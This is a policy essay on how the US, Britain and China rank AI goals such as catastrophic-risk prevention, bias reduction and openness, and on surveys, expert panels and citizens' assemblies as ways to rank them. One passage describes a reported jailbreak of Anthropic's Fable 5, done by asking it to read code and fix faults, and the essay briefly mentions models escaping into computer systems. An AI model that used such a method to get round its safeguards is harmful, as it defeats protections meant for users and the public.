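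The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to give reasons, and the developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court. These are better protections than Anthropic had against the department's order in June. This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though they might still use export law for other reasons.

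The bill barely addresses bias. Trahan's plan gives the federal government control over how companies develop models and leaves discrimination to the states, as she told Axios when her first draft, the Great American AI Act, came out in June. That division is awkward because a hiring tool can acquire a bias from the training of its underlying model. The June draft would have overridden a California law that requires developers of all sizes to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). Auditors looking for the source of a bias would have lost that information, and the federal reports on catastrophic risk would not have replaced it.

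The narrower July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. It was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, and would have left rules for companies that use AI in place. The sponsors wanted one national standard, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the bill for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

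On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would set a national minimum and let states go further. The full text was not yet public at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her prospects improved when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November's elections.

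Under the new version, a state law would survive if it was more protective than the federal one. That is easy to judge when the two laws differ only in degree. For example, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than a 15-day one. It is much harder when the goals conflict. Suppose a state allowed developers fewer redactions in their safety reports than federal law does. Researchers would learn more about the models, but so might attackers, and a court would have to decide whether that made the state law more protective.

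## Ranking by executive decision in the United States, Britain and China

While Congress debated AI legislation, President Trump reordered the goals several times without a new statute. Presidents and ministers can tell agencies which risks to study, what to buy and which companies need a licence, and their decisions can take effect within hours. They seldom publish a comparison of a decision's benefits and drawbacks. Presidential orders are exempt from the cost-benefit analysis that agencies carry out for major regulations, and export law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

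| Decision | Goal that rose | Goal that fell | What the government published |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on safety and equity, October 2023 | Preventing catastrophe and reducing bias | Freedom from federal oversight | The order, then a study of open weights |
| Revocation of that order, January 2025 | Innovation | Preventing catastrophe and reducing bias | General reasons |
| New remit for Britain's AI institute, February 2025 | Security | Reducing bias | A press release |
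| US Action Plan and procurement order, July 2025 | Open models and political neutrality | Reducing bias between groups | General reasons |
| US limits on Anthropic and OpenAI models, June 2026 | Security | Access to closed models | No details of the danger |
| US testing framework, August 2026 | Security for closed models, openness for the rest | Advance testing of open models | Nothing by 10 September |
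| Draft Chinese export controls, October 2026 | Security | Openness | Proposed thresholds and general reasons |

### Safety and equity in one order

AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), which President Biden issued in October 2023, lists safety, privacy, competition and action against algorithmic discrimination among its aims. It required developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. It also told agencies to look for discrimination by software in areas such as housing and public benefits. In March 2024 the White House budget office required agencies using AI systems that affected people's rights to check whether those systems treated groups unequally, and to stop using them if the agencies could not reduce the problem.

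An executive can treat both safety and equity as minimum requirements as long as measures for one do not undermine the other. With published weights they might, and Biden did not settle in his order how to handle such weights. He asked for advice, which led to NTIA's 2024 report. That report appears to be the only published study behind any of these decisions that compared the benefits of open weights with their risks.

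Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The White House argued that the order's requirements burdened companies and threatened American leadership in AI, but published no estimate of the burden. The duty to report safety tests cannot have burdened the industry much, because only a few companies trained models that large. The conditions on agencies affected far more systems. In April 2025, the budget office replaced those conditions with rules that still require agencies to test important systems and consider civil rights, but no longer specifically require them to find and reduce unequal treatment of groups.

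### Two meanings of bias

In March 2025 Wired reported that the US standards institute, NIST, had changed its instructions to outside researchers working with its AI safety institute. The new version dropped "AI fairness" and prioritized reducing "ideological bias". That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan advised NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

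The procurement order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", gave the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when people asked for pictures of them. Producing false pictures is a real fault, but it is different from rating a Black applicant's CV lower than an identical one from a white applicant. A model can have either fault without the other. Because the order mainly addresses political slant, an agency could certify a model as unbiased without anyone measuring how it treats different groups.

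The order does not forbid companies to test for unequal treatment, but it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas that should not be built into models. A cautious supplier might therefore stop correcting a hiring model's treatment of race, or stop telling customers about it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that developers would abandon efforts to reduce bias, which would make their models less accurate. The administration answered that people increasingly rely on language models for facts, so the government should not buy models in which ideology comes before accuracy. The order covers only federal purchases, but few developers would want to maintain a separate model for the government.

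Guidance issued in December 2025 slightly increased transparency by telling agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as a summary of a model's training, risks and limitations. It does not call for suppliers to publish model weights, a demand the order told officials to avoid where practicable.

The Action Plan still encouraged companies to publish weights. It argued that open models let start-ups and researchers work without depending on a closed provider, and that American models could become a worldwide standard. To address catastrophic risk, it called for CAISI, the renamed American institute, to test leading models for national security risks, and for federally funded laboratories to buy genetic material only from suppliers that screen their customers. By mid-2025 the administration had kept a smaller programme on catastrophic risk and had largely given up measuring bias between groups.

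The Trump administration then opposed Colorado's attempt to reduce such bias. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. The department later joined xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. But a company can often reduce unequal results without making models give false answers, by choosing among equally accurate models.

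### Britain takes bias out of its institute's remit

When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government promised it would examine every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI for biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

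Kyle said the change would protect citizens from people who wanted to use AI against them, and help the economy grow. Neither reason explains why the institute had to stop looking at bias. The announcement did not compare the two kinds of harm. Ministers could change the institute's remit with a press release, without making that comparison, because the institute is part of a government department and no statute defines its job.

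It is unclear how much work on bias Britain lost. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which suggests that it had been doing little on bias. The institute continued to work on some social harms, and its researchers later helped to lead a study of nearly 77,000 people on how well chatbots change political opinions. But the public no longer had the institute's commitment to work on bias, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms that the institute had dropped.

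A defender of the change could argue that Britain already has bodies for this. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, and the Information Commissioner's Office oversees the use of personal data. The security institute's technical staff are scarce, so it makes sense for them to do work that no other body can.

This argument is weaker for general-purpose models. The institute can test some of these before release, and an equality regulator normally cannot. The institute also started with £100 million of public money, while the equality commission has had about £17 million a year to enforce discrimination law in every part of British life. If the institute is sending thousands of prompts to a model, adding pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name would cost little. Most of this conflict is therefore about money and staff, and the government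 could have eased it by letting the equality commission run its own tests through the institute.

### From a voluntary test to a compulsory shutdown

Trump's attention returned to catastrophic risk in spring 2026, after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software. In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch him sign an order on testing such models, then cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

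He signed a very similar order on 2 June. The original draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release, and companies had asked for 14. They settled on 30, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Under the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to set up three things:

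- secret tests of hacking ability, which the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models were "covered frontier models"
- a voluntary scheme through which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before other trusted partners received it
- a way for the government and the developer to choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could prepare

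This is a form of staged release, though a developer can decline to take part. The order does not authorise anyone to require a licence for new models. It also addresses only one kind of catastrophic risk. The tests measure hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking. The order does not deal with discrimination.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a compulsory licence anyway, using export law. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its faults.

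Anthropic argued that this added almost no risk because the flaws found in the demonstration it reviewed were few, minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release, since no company can make its safeguards perfect. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check it.

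OpenAI soon faced a similar restriction. The government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI also agreed to let the government approve every customer, according to an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

The department withdrew the licence requirement for Anthropic's models on 30 June, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means a product reaches someone who is not supposed to have it. Lutnick also wrote that the government had been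 making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. These are different concerns, and Lutnick did not explain in either statement whether the danger had fallen or officials had overestimated it.

House members from both parties had asked on 18 June for the legal justification for the export controls, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls in Bipartisan Letter*. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a statute to set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

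### The exemption for open weights

On 4 August the White House described its finished testing framework to AI companies at a private meeting. Open-weight models would be exempt, but news reports differed on whose. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described an exemption for American companies, while *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times), citing Bloomberg's sources, described one for Chinese models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the policy would exempt open models in general. The three reports are compatible, but outsiders could not check them against the framework, which the White House had still not published on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

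| Models | Can the developer withdraw them? | Federal control in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Compulsory licence for foreign users, which led to a complete shutdown for 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | Government approval of each customer |
| Later closed American models with leading hacking ability | Yes | Voluntary testing before release |
| American open-weight models | No | None under the framework |
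| Chinese open-weight models | No | None under the framework |

The government thus placed its strictest controls on models that developers could withdraw after release, and placed none on open models, which could not be withdrawn. If only one of the two types could be tested before release, the risk of an irreversible mistake would favour testing the open model.

Part of the explanation is that open models trailed the leading closed models in hacking ability by months, so a threshold based on the best hacking ability would mostly have covered closed models anyway. But this gap doesn't justify the exemption, because the framework wouldn't cover open models below the threshold even without one. The exemption only has an effect once an open model crosses the threshold, which is when a test would be most useful.

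Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, adds that open models might face review later if they made a leap in capability. Such a review would help only if officials learned of the leap before the developer published the weights, and the exemption gives the developer no reason to tell them.

The administration's public reasons were mostly about growth. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and the framework had to be flexible. He predicted formal regulation would strangle innovation and be out of date within 48 hours. This is a reasonable objection to a detailed list of required safeguards, but a much weaker one to a request to see a model 30 days early, which would not need rewriting each time models improved. The objection also does not explain why early access was acceptable for closed models but not for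 open ones.

A more practical reason to leave out Chinese models was that Moonshot and Z.AI would have little incentive to join a voluntary American scheme. Asking only American developers of open models to wait could then help their Chinese competitors. But a 30-day wait is short compared with the months it takes to train a leading model, and the government could have invited American companies that publish weights, such as Nvidia, to take part.

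Critics such as Amodei and MacCarthy wanted the same tests for open and closed models. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, had already objected to the June order because it did not let the government block a dangerous release. The government would still lack that power even if the framework covered open models, though Ramkumar describes industry executives who thought it risky for a company to bypass a voluntary review.

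Secrecy made the framework harder to defend. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not to hide which models must be tested. Ramkumar reports that developers and officials might disagree about which models had "state-of-the-art" hacking ability, and a published definition would help resolve such disagreements.

Restrictions on closed models can also make open ones more attractive. A business that lost Fable for 18 days had a new reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told AFP that depending on one leading model makes a product less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in OpenRouter's traffic fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Lower prices for Chinese models are a more likely cause than the June restrictions, which came too late to explain much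 of the fall.

By late November, a White House official had told Reuters that "strong support" for open-weight models was the administration's "clear and long-standing policy", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. People familiar with the matter said in the same report that Trump and Vice-President Vance had helped persuade Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang as chief executive, partly because they saw him as a protector of American open models.

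The record is less consistent than the official suggested. In July, senior officials threatened sanctions against Chinese developers, and in November others were considering a rule on disclosing the use of Chinese models. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports no mention of open weights in the White House's August strategy for technology and national security, though the strategy's lists are not meant to be complete. A government can consistently support American open models and be hostile to Chinese ones, but an exemption that covers both does not clearly serve either aim.

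The administration's next step also relied on voluntary promises. Six companies that had signed its AI accord in September agreed on 3 December to appoint outside auditors by the end of the month, and to aim for an independent board committee review by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies would also announce how they planned to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. The six include Meta and Nvidia, which publish model weights. Their internal controls could catch a dangerous model during training, but not after its release.

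### China's equal emphasis on development and security

China's 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", ranking neither goal first. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, connects this wording with Xi Jinping's 2014 declaration that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, so "security" here can cover censorship, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

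Chinese officials treat some kinds of bias as a security problem, so they do not have to choose between bias and security as Britain did. A 2024 technical standard for chatbots that serve the Chinese public lists 31 risks that companies should test for. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age, and others concern threats to the state. However, the standard mainly deals with what a chatbot writes, and a model that produces no insulting text might still give women's CVs lower ratings.

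Equal emphasis gives officials little guidance when the two goals conflict. On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China had to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a promise to keep publishing weights whatever the risk. Webster disagrees, noting that Xi turned next to risk awareness and control, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 plan, before large language models existed.

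Chinese officials had been discussing restrictions before the speech. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July that they had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Concern about American models such as Mythos had added to the pressure.

Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it must have considered their risks acceptable. He suggests several benefits that may have outweighed those risks. Open models spread Chinese technology and goodwill abroad, help start-ups attract investors, and undercut the prices of American companies. They also suit developers that have too few chips to serve many users themselves. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind, because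 it already watches the internet closely and the largest models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He considers it entirely possible that a growing threat of cyberattacks on China will change the government's mind.

Uren (2026) had made a similar prediction in July in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. He thought a government that valued control so highly would not tolerate for long the publication of hacking tools with removable safeguards. China's commerce ministry proposed its export controls in October, citing the danger that non-state groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

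China probably has other motives besides security. The Straits Times reports that the draft covers 40 technologies, including 12 in solar power, which have nothing to do with AI attacks. China leads the solar industry and may want to keep its advantage. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, though it hasn't done so yet. Companies that depend on those models would then have a reason to stay on good terms with the Chinese government.

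China's draft export controls are close to the reverse of American policy. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft would require a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, but would not restrict access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The US government restricted hosted services in June and exempted published weights in August. China's approach suits the risk better, because a developer can shut down a hosted service later, though automatic licences for open-source exports could weaken the controls.

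The proposed threshold of two trillion parameters could also soon cover many ordinary releases if other developers follow Alibaba, which announced in September that it planned models of between five and ten trillion. But companies could at least see this problem and object to it, because the ministry published the thresholds and accepted comments until 15 November. By contrast, an American developer had to ask the government to find out whether its closed model was above the US threshold.

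## Asking the public and experts to rank the goals

Before ranking these goals, a government could survey the public, ask a panel of experts to compare the risks, or bring together a group of citizens to study the choice and then make recommendations.

### What surveys have asked

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared pairs of imaginary regulations that differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose a regulation 12 percentage points more often when it put safety first, about four times the effect of either of the other differences. The preference for safety was clear in every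 country except China, where it was small enough to be due to chance.

This method, called a conjoint experiment, makes people choose between goals rather than ask for all of them. But the choice was between safety and innovation, and "safety" could cover several goals. People might have been worried about biased arrests when they wanted safe police software, and about humans losing control when they wanted safe weapons.

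Anthropic (2026) published a larger survey, the first Anthropic Public Record, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms worried them. Job losses came first (64%), followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). More people worried about criminals, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Majorities supported more than a minimal government role in privacy (56%) and child safety (52%), but not in the other six policy areas, which included national security.

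Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people think about AI regulation. But the survey's main limitation here is that respondents could ask for government action in all eight areas, including both privacy and national security, without ranking them.

### How wording and cost change the answers

Whether a policy gets majority support can depend on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters. 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was to build it under no AI-specific rules, but 38% supported the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards.

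In the same poll, 78% chose mandatory safety standards for advanced AI and 8% chose no regulation. The institute, which campaigns for regulation, described the standards as preventing biological weapons and keeping AI under human control, and the alternative as leaving all responsibility to users. This wording probably made the standards more attractive.

Campaigners choose their wording with such effects in mind. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern about AI. Some of the researchers work for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to look for effective wording.

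Answers also depend on whether people have to give anything up. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. The two groups differed in many ways, but neither had to name a problem that should become less of a priority. In a poll that did include a cost, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, only 12% supported a data centre that would raise monthly energy prices by $50.

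None of these surveys made people choose between less bias and a lower risk of catastrophe. A conjoint experiment could do so by offering packages like these:

| | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair job rejections prevented each year | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Reduction in the yearly chance of a pandemic | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost to each household | $20 a year | $20 a year |

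Researchers could vary the numbers to estimate how many unfair rejections people would accept to reduce a risk by a given amount. The result would still be uncertain, because most people find it hard to tell a risk of one in 100,000 from one in a million. If people's answers barely changed when the risk became ten times larger, a government should not treat the answers as a precise measure of what people value.

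A clear majority would not settle the ranking either. Most people may never face discrimination by a hiring tool, so they might give the problem little weight and always outvote the applicants who do. That is one reason to protect some interests as rights. Elections are an even less precise measure of the public's priorities. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice in November 2026. This result gives Congress a reason to act, but does not show whether voters wanted protection from job losses, biased software or higher electricity bills.

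### Whether fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Some critics think talk of catastrophe diverts attention from bias, privacy and other present harms. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, urged people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. A House of Lords committee similarly warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee accepted that catastrophes were possible but thought them less likely.

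Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

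Participants then rated different risks on measures such as how likely each outcome was "within the next ten years". The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
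| The same | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would appear to be supported by chance.

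The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, and in the first experiment they also raised concern about immediate harm. The critics' best evidence is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question. In all groups of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. These results are fairly good evidence that reading a few headlines about catastrophe does not make people care less about present harms.

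These experiments are much weaker evidence about governments. Participants could raise their ratings of both kinds of risk, but governments have limited money, staff and legislative time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

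The critics' case is stronger on these grounds. Young researchers tend to follow grants and jobs, so a few years of generous funding for one problem can determine which experts a regulator is able to hire a decade later. Opinion surveys would not detect this. Critics also worry about private money. The article on the Global Digital Compact argues that rich countries' focus on existential risk draws investment into the digital economy while people in poorer countries bear the harm.

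It is harder to show that fear of catastrophe causes these effects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for the investment boom, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and rapid development then made people more worried about catastrophe. Government decisions are also mixed evidence. Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its agenda when it turned towards security, as the critics would expect. But President Biden addressed bias and catastrophic risk in one order, and President Trump revoked the protections against both together.

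A smaller share of funding doesn't necessarily mean less money, either. Suppose warnings about catastrophe lead a funder to raise its AI research spending from $10 million to $16 million, while the share for bias research falls from 50% to 40%. That research would receive $6.4 million instead of $5 million. To test the critics' claim properly, researchers would have to follow grants, hearings and hiring over several years and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

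### What an expert panel can settle

Most people cannot judge how likely a model is to help with a biological attack, so governments also ask specialists. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, collects their judgements anonymously over several rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used it with 272 experts from 37 countries:

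1. They recruited people with relevant jobs or publications and gave them definitions of 24 risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
2. In September 2025, each expert rated the risks in his or her own field. For severity, experts divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They could also explain their ratings.
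3. In October, the organisers showed the experts how everyone had answered and why, without names, and let them change their ratings.
4. In November, they repeated this with the October answers. In all, 214 experts completed the three rounds.

Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and exchanging reasons can clear up misunderstandings. Neither guarantees agreement, and Saeri and colleagues reported the remaining differences as well as the averages.

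Assuming no new precautions, the experts on average put the chance of catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. The figure was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for concentrated power. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the three estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 11%. Neither discrimination nor loss of privacy was among the five most severe risks. When the experts each named their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but at only 26.8%.

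These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. US agencies value a life at $10 million, which would make a million deaths equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. The experts' factual estimates therefore depended on a value judgement about how to compare those harms.

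The panel may also have been unusually worried, since people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more concerned than other experts, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The ranking also leaves out how easily each risk could be reduced, and a government might do more good by tackling a smaller risk that it knows how to fix.

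Better evidence could settle some of the disagreements. Saeri and colleagues consider disputes about who is vulnerable to AI risks largely factual, but disputes about who should be responsible largely about values. Experts can estimate how many unfair rejections an audit would prevent and how much a test would reduce the risk of a pandemic, but ranking the goals also requires a value judgment about how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death.

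Experts can still help people understand what is at stake. For instance, a researcher who has interviewed rejected applicants may know that repeated refusals damage their health. This adds to the information about consequences that other people can weigh for themselves.

Letting experts choose the weights could also skew the result. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. In Anthropic's survey, 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government, so some people might welcome government by experts. But voters cannot remove a panel whose priorities they dislike, as they can a government. Hadfield and Clark see a similar democratic problem when governments leave choices about values to technical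 standards bodies.

### Citizens who study the choice first

Citizens' deliberation is meant to combine ordinary people's values with better information. In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a representative sample of the population and give participants balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the subject in small groups and question specialists who disagree. They answer the same questions before and after this process so that organisers can see whether their views have changed.

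The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll about Colorado's first AI Act, which the state later replaced. The participants were 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The lab also surveyed control groups of 273 and 67 people. Similar changes of opinion among participants and controls would suggest a cause other than the discussions, such as the news. The Colorado results are imprecise because percentages from a sample of 52 people have a margin of error of about 14 points.

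Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumers' rights and companies' legal duties. The organisers focused on software that makes predictions about people, so the agenda did not require participants to weigh bias against catastrophic risk. Sponsors can also influence the agenda. DoorDash and Microsoft joined a forum on AI agents that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab convened, and companies that build or use agents have an interest in which questions people discuss.

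In an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and others, listed on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, participants became more willing to let AI help make decisions after they learned about specific uses. A briefing that concentrated on failures might have had the opposite effect, so people with opposing views should check briefing materials.

A citizens' assembly goes further by asking its members to agree on recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals in November 2025. A list that long can leave the government to decide what comes first. An assembly would reveal more about priorities if its members had to divide a fixed budget among, say, bias audits, privacy enforcement and tests for dangerous capabilities. Experts could estimate what each sum would achieve,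 show how much their estimates differ, and leave the division to the citizens. If several assemblies independently reached similar results, a government could be more confident that the answer did not depend on who took part.

Even then, a few dozen people chosen by lot have no mandate to make law. Ireland has dealt with this by treating assemblies as advisers. One recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its members could publish a ranking of the goals and explain it, and legislators who rejected the ranking would face pressure to say why.
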